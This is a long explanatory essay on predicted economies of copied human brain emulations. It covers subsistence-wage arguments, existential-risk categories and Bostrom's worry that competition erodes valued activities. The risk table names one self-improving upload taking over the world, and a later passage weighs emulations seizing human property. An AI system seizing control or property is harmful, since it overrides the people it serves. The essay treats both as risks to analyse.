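# Malthusian emulation economies as a catastrophe without extinction

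## Copied workers, and how a future with surviving minds can count as a catastrophe

A Malthusian emulation economy is a predicted society in which most workers are human minds running as software, so cheap to copy that competition holds their pay near the cost of keeping them running. The prediction comes mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who finds such a world strange but not dystopian. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander have argued that it could lose nearly everything of value, even though it would be full of minds descended from humans. Bostrom mostly argues that nobody can rule out this outcome. Alexander doubts that emulated minds will arrive before other kinds of AI, but he expects this outcome if they do.

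### What an emulation is

An emulation is a human mind run as software from a detailed scan of a brain. Hanson and Bostrom at first called emulations "uploads", as some of the literature still does. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes the process. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Image-processing software would turn the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the synapses connecting them and the strength of each connection. Researchers would add computational models of how these basic elements behave, then run the complete model on a large enough computer.

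In this account, emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the task to "porting" a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port software without understanding it, provided she understands the language it uses. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. If the model of each unit is good enough, the model of the whole should respond to a given input much as the original brain would.

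Specialists distinguish emulation from simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), says that a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. An employer might not care about the difference, but it matters a good deal to the claim that the workers would be human minds.

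*Book Review: Age of Em* (Alexander, 2016) lists three ways in which an emulation differs from a biological worker. First, it has no natural body. It needs no food, never falls ill, and can live in virtual surroundings where a penthouse or a feast costs almost nothing extra. It does need hardware and energy, and a subsistence wage for an emulation just covers these.

An emulation can also run faster or slower than a biological brain. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of a year of experience passing in an hour. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than the human rate to at least a million times faster, so slowing down would save money. Alexander supposes that $100 rents enough computing power to run an emulation for a year at normal speed. An emulation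 with $10 in savings and a 1 per cent return would earn ten cents a year, enough to run indefinitely at a thousandth of normal speed and experience about one week every twenty years.

Whoever controls an emulation's file can copy it, pause it, restore it from a backup or delete it, and this difference from human workers has the largest economic consequences. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, while a copy has all the skills and memories of the original and can start work at once. The two then diverge. A company that wants a thousand programmers could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. In his 1994 essay Hanson imagined a labour market in which a large fraction of all contract lawyers were copies of one person.

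Copying would also change the working day. Alexander, building on Hanson's book, describes a surgeon who sleeps for one night. The employer stores the rested mind, runs a copy until it tires, deletes that copy and starts a new one from the stored version, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again. Hanson calls a short-lived copy made for one task and then ended or retired a "spur", and he expects spurs to do most of the work. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as a stretch of experience they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death.

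### Malthusian conditions, and who sets the rules

A Malthusian condition is a state in which population grows until average income falls to about subsistence. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English political economist. He argued that better living conditions for the poor would lead to more surviving children, and so to more mouths to feed, until most people were as poor as before. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom put recent world growth at about 3 per cent a year for the economy and just over 1 per cent for the population, so average income grew by roughly 2 per cent a year. Malthus's prediction failed because output grew faster than he expected and births fell.

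Humans reproduce slowly, which has helped to hold their population down. Emulations would not have this limit, and Bostrom thought their population might double in days or less. Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander therefore all expected free copying to push wages down to subsistence.

Whether anyone could restrict the copying depends on how power is distributed. In a multipolar outcome, many independent powers compete and none can set rules for all. The Malthusian forecast applies to these outcomes, because if one country limits copying and its neighbour does not, the neighbour gets the cheaper workforce. A singleton, by contrast, is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, and it could contain a great variety of groups and ways of life.

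### Catastrophe without extinction

Low wages, however widespread, are not obviously comparable with the end of humanity. The comparison depends on a definition that *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced. The paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome, either extinction or the permanent loss of most of the good the future could have held.

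Bostrom arrived at this by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a harm endurable if the victims can recover from it or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, death is terminal, but so are severe permanent brain injury and life imprisonment, because they take away the life the person hoped to lead. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humanity as a whole, including its successors. Because the classification depends largely on permanence, Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an endurable horror, since humanity could eventually recover.

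He then divided existential risks into four groups.

| Group | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | A fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life | Nuclear war |
| Crunches | Human life continues but never develops into anything beyond its present form | Exhausted resources prevent recovery after a collapse |
| Shrieks | An advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One self-improving upload takes over the world |
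| Whimpers | An advanced civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses what we value, or keeps only a trace of it | Evolution erodes our core values |

Emulations appear in two of these groups. A single emulation that makes itself vastly more intelligent and shuts everyone else out would be a shriek. The Malthusian economy, in which many emulations compete, is a whimper. In Bostrom's outline, agents who spend part of their resources on "hobbies", or unprofitable activities they value, lose ground to agents who spend nothing on them. The loss could take a long time, without any single disastrous event. Bostrom still thought it might call for early action, because the process could be impossible to stop once under way.

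It is less clear than the table suggests how much has to disappear before this counts as an existential catastrophe. If courts enforced property rights almost perfectly, even across space, the hobbyists would keep everything they owned and only their share of the total would shrink. Bostrom feared that they would die out without this protection. He said that a future with it might or might not be a whimper, depending on how much potential went to waste. A small, comfortable population of humans beside an immense economy of joyless workers is therefore a borderline case under his definition.

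The definition also depends on a view of what is valuable. Bostrom conceded this about shrieks, since nobody can identify them without knowing what is desirable, and the same must hold for whimpers. Someone who thinks hard-working emulations would lead good lives can accept the whole economic forecast and still deny that it describes a catastrophe, which is roughly Hanson's position.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the erosion of values by evolution appeared to have "significant probability", but he gave no figure. His often-repeated estimate of at least 25 per cent covers existential disasters of every kind. In the 2004 paper he said that he was not predicting this outcome and that his aim was to weaken the assumption that evolution can be trusted to go well.

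### The main texts

Hanson's essay came first, appearing in the magazine *Extropy* in March 1994. He forecast a population explosion among uploads and a steep fall in wages, but also a rise in total wealth from which almost everyone could gain. He argued against trying to delay the transition. Bostrom's 2002 paper outlined the pessimistic case in eleven steps, and the full version followed in 2004 in the anthology *Death and Anti-Death*.

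Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on multipolar outcomes. That same year, Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, carried his essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that destroys whatever does not help anyone to compete. Hanson's book on the subject, *The Age of Em*, was officially published on 1 June 2016, and a revised paperback with about 18 per cent more text followed two years later. Alexander gave his fullest judgement on the emulation economy in his review of the book, published on 28 May 2016.

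Hanson made modest claims for the book. He wrote, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent without assuming that they did.

### Emulation or AI first

One of those assumptions is that emulations arrive before other software can match human workers. Hanson argued in 1994 that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so computers as powerful as a brain would exist long before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent. Porting a human mind to such a computer would avoid the problem. In *The Age of Em* he expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human ability.

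Alexander thought this was the weakest part of the book. Hanson based his view that AI progresses slowly on conversations with experienced researchers, who told him that their own fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human level in twenty years. At a constant pace, the full distance would take two to four centuries, though Alexander reports Hanson's conclusion as at least 400 years. Hanson set aside formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which had produced estimates of under fifty years. Yet Alexander objected that Hanson seemed to have asked no neuroscientists about the progress of brain scanning and instead cited a few enthusiastic futurists. Hanson had also argued that extra research funding produces disproportionately little extra progress. Alexander looked up the study behind this claim and found that it covered government spending on agricultural research.

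He also argued from the history of engineering. People built cars without imitating muscle and aeroplanes without flapping wings, and they generally get a new machine to work before they understand the biology. Biology is hard to copy even when people try to reproduce every detail. In 2016 the OpenWorm project, then the leading attempt to simulate a nematode worm, made no bold claims that its model behaved like the animal.

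Ten years later the field has advanced but is still confined to small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviour. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain, or even recorded 90 per cent of the neurons at once. They estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, but it had not released the part of the work that was new, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. A map of the male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, followed in September. According to 新智元 (2026), in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了*, a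 graduate student had it steering a fly in the video game Minecraft two days later, helped only by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, says brains of under a million neurons could be emulated within the decade. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

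Hanson allowed in 1994 that a good enough model of the brain's small units might be hard to find, and it has been so far. Neuroscientists still cannot reliably infer what a neuron does from a map of its connections, and they do not know which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Hanson's forecast that emulation would arrive within a century may yet prove right, since most of that century remains. His view that it would arrive before AI of general human ability looks much weaker. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong whose author worked on it with an AI model, concludes that this order is unlikely. It also estimates that one human emulation at normal speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. At 20,000 chips each, the entire world stock projected for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. These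 are rough calculations about a technology that does not exist, but early emulations that needed so many chips would be far from cheap labour.

The digital workers that companies now copy in large numbers are AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, not scans of human brains. This matters most for Hanson's forecast, which depends on human minds remaining worth hiring. He wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost. If such AI arrives before uploads do, the era may never begin. Bostrom's worry depends less on which comes first, because he applied the point about near-instant reproduction to both.

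## Why free copying is expected to push wages to subsistence

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm can rent the hardware for one more emulation for $1,000 a year, and that the copy would do work worth $50,000. The firm would profit from making the copy, and so would its competitors. Each new copy adds to the supply of that kind of work and lowers its price, but copying stays profitable until pay falls to about $1,000, the price of the hardware. Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander all reason this way. Bostrom uses the argument to show how a bad outcome could happen, while Alexander treats it as the first step towards one that he expects if emulations arrive.

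### What sets an emulation's pay

In 1994 Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself, but is approached by someone offering to pay for a copy. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on the wages it could earn. The copy wouldn't need savings, because a lender could pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its wages. Most lawyers might refuse, but a small minority who accept is enough to drive wages down, provided it has too many members to conspire to keep their pay up. They go on copying until wages reach the lowest level that any of them will take. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers overall.

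Hanson told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would cover the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. Copying makes the training share tiny. If a million copies share a legal education that costs $1 million, it adds one dollar to the cost of each lawyer.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects most of the extra pay for smarter or healthier workers to disappear, because employers could have as many of the best workers as they wanted. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

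Cheaper hardware wouldn't help the workers either, because firms would make more copies and pay would fall with the cost of hardware. Hanson argued in a mailing-list exchange about overpopulation that the hardware each mind needs affects how many minds there are at first but doesn't change the forecast of subsistence wages.

Wages could stop falling before they reached subsistence if almost every capable emulation refused to make copies at the going wage. Hanson doubted that refusal would last, since emulations willing to work for less would make more copies and soon outnumber the others. He expected wages to settle where any further cut would reduce productivity so much that workers couldn't cover even their reduced costs. That level is a little above bare survival, because some extra spending on a worker raises productivity enough to pay for itself.

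In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attached conditions to the forecast. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, lists them in *Superintelligence 17*: cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. The forecast depends on property protection because nobody will finance copies without a reliable way to collect the debt, and on light regulation because an enforced limit on copying would keep wages up.

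### A worked example

A standard economic formula shows how much copying it would take to cut wages this far. The numbers are again illustrative. Let output be K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers, human or emulated. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is 0.6 × (K/L)^0.4. The wage therefore depends only on capital per worker.

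Because of the exponent of 0.4, a fifty-fold fall in pay, from $50,000 to $1,000, requires the number of workers per unit of capital to rise by a factor of 50^2.5, or about 17,700. If capital stays fixed, that takes about 14 doublings of the workforce, each of which cuts pay by about 24 per cent. Total output and the income from each unit of capital both rise about 350-fold, while the typical worker earns one-fiftieth as much as before.

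With returns that high, investors would build more capital, and each new factory or machine would raise wages again. How far wages fall depends on whether capital or the number of emulated workers grows faster.

| Growth of capital for each doubling of the workforce | Workforce doublings before pay falls fifty-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Half a doubling (41 per cent) | 28 |
| Nine-tenths of a doubling (87 per cent) | 141 |
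| A full doubling | Pay never falls |

If capital grows as fast as the number of workers, each worker has as many tools as before and produces as much, so wages don't fall. But investors choose between building factories and funding copies, and they will keep funding copies as long as a copy brings in more than its hardware costs.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson built this choice into a formal model of emulations and other machines that can replace people. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody makes them, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors add machine workers until a worker earns no more than the computer costs to rent. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which would cut wages to a fiftieth of their earlier level in just over eleven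 years. With his cautious parameter values, the economy's growth rate jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year.

The speed of this change is much less certain than its direction. Bostrom wrote in 2004 that the transition could be almost instantaneous. But every running copy needs hardware, so the workforce can grow only as fast as factories make computers. According to *Book Review*, Hanson noted that present-day factories can produce machinery equal to their own in one to three months, and he thought an emulation economy might double every month, week or even day. Caplan, writing on Econlib, said political, technological and social bottlenecks were too numerous for the world economy ever to double even once a year.

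In the worked example, the fifty-fold fall in wages takes 14 months if the workforce doubles every month and the stock of capital stays fixed. It takes about 32 years if the workforce doubles every two years and other capital doubles every sixteen. Either period would start only once emulations made up a noticeable part of the workforce.

### Why Malthus has looked wrong for two centuries

Rising wages are a recent exception. Hanson pointed out in a passage on Econlib (2016) that near-subsistence incomes were normal for almost all animals, and for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Bostrom's explanation of why wages rose matters to the forecast, because if copying would remove the causes, the last two centuries are a poor guide to future wages.

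Bostrom gave two reasons why the human population doesn't grow faster. First, a couple can have at most about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Second, people don't want as many descendants as they could have. Evolution gave them desires for sex and for raising children, which produced large families before contraception existed, but few people care about the number of their descendants as such. A man who did would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Bostrom called this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires haven't adapted to present conditions.

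Hanson thought they eventually would if conditions stayed the same long enough. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an aversion to birth control, and culture could change faster than genes. His example was the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes contraception and whose women averaged nine children. Groups like this need many generations to become a majority, and he argued that the world currently changes too fast for evolution to keep up.

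Copying removes the delay of pregnancy and childhood, so differences in emulations' willingness to copy themselves would change the makeup of the population almost immediately. Suppose only one emulation in a million is willing to copy itself freely, and its copies double in number every month. After 20 months they would be as numerous as all the others together. Employers and lenders would speed this up by seeking out the willing ones.

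A guaranteed income would make the problem worse if everyone remained free to copy. Bostrom said that such a scheme would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew. If output doubled in four weeks while the number of claimants doubled every week, each claimant's share would fall to an eighth of its original size. *Superintelligence* adds that population grows to the limit of resources when new minds draw on a common pool, but not when parents must provide for their own copies. Requiring parents to do so is a possible way out. A family that made few copies could then keep its wealth, but it could not protect its wages, because other families' copies would still compete for its jobs.

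Expanding into space would only postpone the limit. Even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain new territory at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, as Bostrom noted, while a freely copying population grows exponentially. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of such an expansion, the volume within reach would grow eightfold, while a population growing by 1 per cent a year would increase about 21,000-fold.

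Hanson believes that incomes will eventually return to subsistence even without emulations, only much later. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he put median world income at about five times subsistence. He argued that growth at today's rates couldn't last another ten thousand years, and that population could then outgrow output again.

### What would happen to biological humans

Human workers would compete in the same labour market while still needing food and housing. According to Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, human pay would be around the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, so how biological humans fared would depend on what they owned.

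Hanson has long expected humans to do well. He argued in 1994 that a person whose wealth was spread across every kind of asset, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, would gain more from those assets than she lost in wages, so she could stop working and still grow richer. *The Age of Em* describes humans living comfortably on the margins of emulation society. Alexander predicts that if the economy doubles every day, bank balances could too, and people would spend enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of emulations in luxury for life. Caplan summarises the same forecast on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth.

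In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom described a bleaker possibility, in which most humans might do no work and scrape by on small savings or state support, perhaps unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality around them. Grace thought this unlikely. She expected humans to do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of their property from thieves and clever dealers, and didn't multiply too much themselves. The risk of their failing to meet any of these conditions didn't seem very large to her.

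Grace is right about people who own capital, but her first condition leaves out people who have only their labour to sell. Hanson's argument has the same gap. He showed that total wealth would rise enough for almost everyone to gain, but that doesn't mean everyone would. He advised people to diversify before the transition, perhaps by selling a share of their future wages, and admitted that many might not bother and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. Anyone who reached the transition without assets would need charity or public support.

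Human owners would also have to prevent their property from being seized. Caplan thought seizure was the real danger if emulations had human-like characters, because they would far outnumber a human population that held most of the wealth and contributed nothing to production. Emulations would also live through many generations in a short time. Suppose they run a thousand times faster than humans, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance in each of their 25-year generations that they seize human property. Over thirty calendar years, the cumulative risk would be about 70 per cent.

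Hanson expected the era to last a year or two in human time, which would lower the figure to about 8 per cent. He also hoped that rich emulations would defend human property for fear of losing their own. Retired emulations would run slowly and live on savings, and he hoped they would share the humans' interests.

### What models of full automation add

Economists have recently modeled wages in an economy where machines can do all human work. The models mostly concern AI, and the number of human workers in them is fixed or changes slowly. Some of the results apply to emulations, but the most reassuring ones don't.

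*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Restrepo, describes the closest match to Hanson's mechanism. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He finds that a worker's pay approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If the necessary chips could produce $80,000 of output a year in other uses, she can earn up to $80,000, because employing her frees the chips. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

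Restrepo also proves that total human wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much to stay in it. This guarantee doesn't cover emulations, which run on computers and can't withdraw to a place without them. A human whose work saves $80,000 worth of computing earns $80,000 and can spend it on herself. An emulation that needs the same computing power to do that work would owe its whole wage in rent, which leaves it at subsistence. If AI could do the job with a tenth of the computing power, the emulation's wage would cover only a tenth of its running costs, so nobody would hire it.

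The protection for humans also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Restrepo says his argument fails if production needs other limited resources, since a zone without AI would have to compete for them. He still thinks the possible loss to workers is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages can rise indefinitely if automation is slow enough, but they collapse once machines can do everything, and the decline is worse if some inputs are in fixed supply.

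*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same type of formula as the worked example above, with land as the fixed input. When investors can expand labour and capital but not land, pay falls even if capital keeps pace with the workforce, so the last row of the table no longer holds. Better technology can offset this for a time. Epoch AI doubts that it can do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129. The writer guesses, without deriving the figures from the formula, that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

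The essay also answers a common objection based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. This implies that humans could still find useful work, but it sets no minimum on what the work would pay, so a person with a job could still earn too little to buy food.

More optimistic papers assume that machines replace workers imperfectly. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds about 3. The elasticity measures how readily employers switch between them when their relative price changes. An emulation of a worker can do any mental work she can, so the elasticity should be far above 3, and wages in this model would fall.

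Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, even as labour's share of income falls. In their model, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends on capital per worker. Their estimates use these countries' current capital per worker, which mass copying could reduce by a factor of thousands.

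People might still hope to keep some kinds of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that they could keep physical jobs for a long time, or even permanently, if automating those jobs takes enormous amounts of computing power. Emulations would make this less likely. A brain already controls a body with the computing power of one brain, so an emulation with a good robot body could do the same job without anyone having to program the skill from scratch.

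*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace from those whose labour only complements it. The first group's pay equals the price of AI during the transition, while the second group's pay rises with output. A copied mind could do either kind of work unless customers insisted on a biological human. Hanson's growth model allows for such customers, who might pay for the status of being served by a real person. If work reserved for humans kept a constant share of the economy, human wages would rise with output again, but emulations would still earn only the cost of their hardware.

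## Bostrom's view: competition could remove what makes minds valuable

Bostrom worries that the competition that holds wages down in an emulation economy would also change the workers, because those who gave up things like singing and joking to work more would multiply faster. Poverty alone would not make such an economy a catastrophe, since most people in history have lived near subsistence and still sang, fell in love and told jokes. Bostrom made this argument about competition most fully in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he presented it as a possibility that nobody can rule out.

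### Why past progress proves little

Bostrom first described the view he wanted to weaken, that evolution will keep leading to better things because it has done so before. He called this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that everything is for the best. The record looks encouraging. Life on Earth started as unconscious replicators and has produced creatures with minds, language and reason. Bostrom also counted cultural and technological change as evolution, and in the past few hundred years these have brought longer lives, more productive work and far more knowledge.

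Bostrom objected that much of this may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before producing any observers. The observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a history of success, just as they would if success were almost certain. Humans have such a history too, so they can't infer from it whether success was likely or rare. He calls this an observation selection effect.

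The luck objection applies better to the rise of intelligent life than to recent progress, because minds had to evolve before anyone could ask the question, while antibiotics and railways were not needed. For the last few centuries, Bostrom has to rely on another objection, that a trend can end even if its earlier course was inevitable. Emulation would remove some of the conditions behind rising incomes, such as slow human reproduction. He sets aside sudden disasters and collapse into simpler forms of life, and focuses on cases where minds and organisations keep becoming more complex while everything people value disappears.

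History offers at least one example of competition making life worse for most people. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if anyone had been able to choose.

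This supports Bostrom's point that fitter need not mean better. The loss wasn't permanent, though, so it wasn't an existential catastrophe, and many of the farmers' descendants are now rich and healthy. Assadi suggests two ways a future loss could last. Technology might stop advancing, so that the practices winning at that point would keep winning indefinitely. Or competition might change what the decision-makers want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would no longer choose what people today would choose.

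### All work and no fun

Bostrom contrasts two kinds of mind. A eudaemonic agent, from the Greek word for flourishing, keeps consciousness and pursues valued activities for their own sake. A fitness-maximizer gives up whatever does not help it gain resources or copy itself. The two can behave alike for a long time. For example, two emulations might both take a walk at noon, one because it likes walking and the other because it works better afterwards. If a programmer finds a setting that refreshes a tired mind in a second, only the first will keep taking walks.

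The 2004 paper has two scenarios. In "Mindless Outsourcers", competition may remove consciousness. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what they might have enjoyed. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, scientific discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. He says people are inclined towards these things because the inclinations were adaptive, which means they helped earlier humans survive and reproduce. He asks why anyone should be confident that they will stay adaptive. The fittest way of life might instead be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", with workers repeating drab tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

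A small disadvantage would be enough to marginalize eudaemonic agents over time. Suppose two groups of emulations start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year on it. The fitness-maximizers reinvest all their income. The eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of theirs on music and holidays, so their wealth grows by only 8 per cent a year. After a century they own about 14 per cent of the total, and after five centuries about 0.01 per cent.

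This could begin without anyone designing a fitness-maximizer. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies and happily forgo leisure to get ahead. Other minds might become fitness-maximizers through enhancement, learning or ordinary growing up. Whole countries might cut back on leisure once they foresaw a competitor overtaking them.

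The argument assumes that leisure and art take time or resources away from work. In the *Superintelligence 18* reading-group discussion, one participant argued that if luxurious surroundings were distracting, emulations who cared about them would lose out to those who cared only about their jobs. Another replied that surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting. Such virtual scenery could well survive, since it requires almost no resources. But a friendship or a novel takes hours that a worker could spend working, so it would have to earn the worker at least as much as those hours of work would. Bostrom considered whether such activities might remain advantageous as displays of hidden qualities, like a peacock's tail, and found several reasons to doubt it.

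He also argued that agents don't deserve to win just because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make the outcome good.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

If fitness-maximizers won, the eudaemonic agents could gradually lose all their resources and die out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. But Bostrom pointed out that they might instead survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

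He did not regard extinction as certain even if the two kinds of agent fought over resources. Unlike plants and animals, these agents could negotiate alliances and might find ways to bind themselves to them permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning side with their safety guaranteed. Others might survive only by suppressing the inclinations that made them eudaemonic, in which case what Bostrom wanted to protect would still be lost.

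In the example above, the eudaemonic agents survive and grow about 2,200 times richer over the century, but their share of the total falls to 14 per cent. Bostrom called this kind of outcome a disaster because "it would entail a tremendous loss of opportunity". He compared the fitness-maximizers to a fire that burns through space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

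In the 2004 paper, Bostrom says the goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep the total above zero, so their shrinking share can't itself be the problem. Robots that owned property and felt nothing could even be welcome if they made more resources available overall. Whether fitness-maximizers do harm depends on what eudaemonic agents would have had without them. They take nothing away if they create wealth that would not otherwise have existed, but the loss could be enormous if they claim stars that eudaemonic agents would have reached a little later. Bostrom feared that loss. Strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already owned, but more efficient competitors would eventually get to all the unclaimed territory first.

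Someone who counts only the survivors' own welfare can still disagree. Suppose a billion eudaemonic people live around one star, and unfeeling fitness-maximizers take a million other stars, each of which could have supported another billion. If the original billion are safe and have all they want, a person with this view sees no disaster, because the people who might have lived around the other stars will never exist and so lose nothing. But someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives will conclude that only about a millionth of the possible value has been achieved.

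Bostrom's argument fits more naturally with adding up everyone's welfare. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, he argued in his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians who reason this way should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. He later gave much the same advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for others.

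Even so, a person who cares only about the survivors has reasons to worry. The billion people might have lived longer or better lives with more resources. Their safety would depend on much stronger neighbours respecting their property for ever, and Bostrom thought it questionable that they could keep it. If the fitness-maximizers are conscious, as they are in the all-work scenario, they are survivors too and their welfare counts. But if none of these worries applies, calling the outcome a disaster requires also believing that it is bad when possible happy people never exist. Extinction of the eudaemonic agents would be a disaster on a wider range of moral views.

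### What *Superintelligence* changed

Ten years later Bostrom reworked the argument for chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. The 2004 paper started from evolution and used emulations as an example, whereas the chapter starts from the economics of cheap digital workers and discusses evolution only after describing their lives. He also drops the word "eudaemonic" and the distinction between the two ways of being outcompeted, but keeps the hobbyists.

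Its opening section, "Of horses and men", is mostly new. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Bostrom then imagines clans with different habits of saving and reproduction. The clans that save most eventually dominate the economy, and he describes them as "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". This outcome resembles the all-work scenario because wealth ends up with those least inclined to enjoy it.

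In the same section, Bostrom allows that machines might come to own nearly the whole economy while humans still grew richer in absolute terms. He says this may sound like modestly good news, though in his paper ten years earlier he had called a very similar outcome a disaster. The two judgements are compatible because in the book he was asking how rich humans would be, and in the paper how much value the future would lose.

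"Life in an algorithmic economy" adds a discussion of worker copies who accept subsistence pay and very short lives. It then asks whether they would enjoy their work, which the 2004 paper had barely considered. The outsourcing scenario is mostly unchanged, but its prediction is weaker. In 2004 Bostrom said that the less efficient hobbyists would be outcompeted over time. In 2014 he said they would lose out if resources flowed, on balance, from less efficient to more efficient participants.

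One part of this section, "Evolution is not necessarily up", keeps both objections to the Panglossian view. It raises the share of planets where life fails to 99.9999 per cent but draws a more cautious conclusion. Bostrom writes that the record of success on Earth may offer "scant support" for optimism, whereas in the paper it offered none. He also objects that evolution has caused enormous suffering among humans and animals. He suspects that people who admire its achievements are judging them as a spectacle, when a future that is fascinating to read about could be terrible to live in.

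The all-work scenario appears here too, with a longer list of things that might disappear, including music, adventure, nature, tradition and spirituality. In 2004 Bostrom had called such a world "radically impoverished". He now said it might seem abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on what the reader considers valuable.

The chapter ends by discussing the singleton. In 2004 Bostrom presented it as the only way to control evolution, but here he mainly asks whether one would form anyway.

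### What counts as a disaster, and how sure Bostrom is

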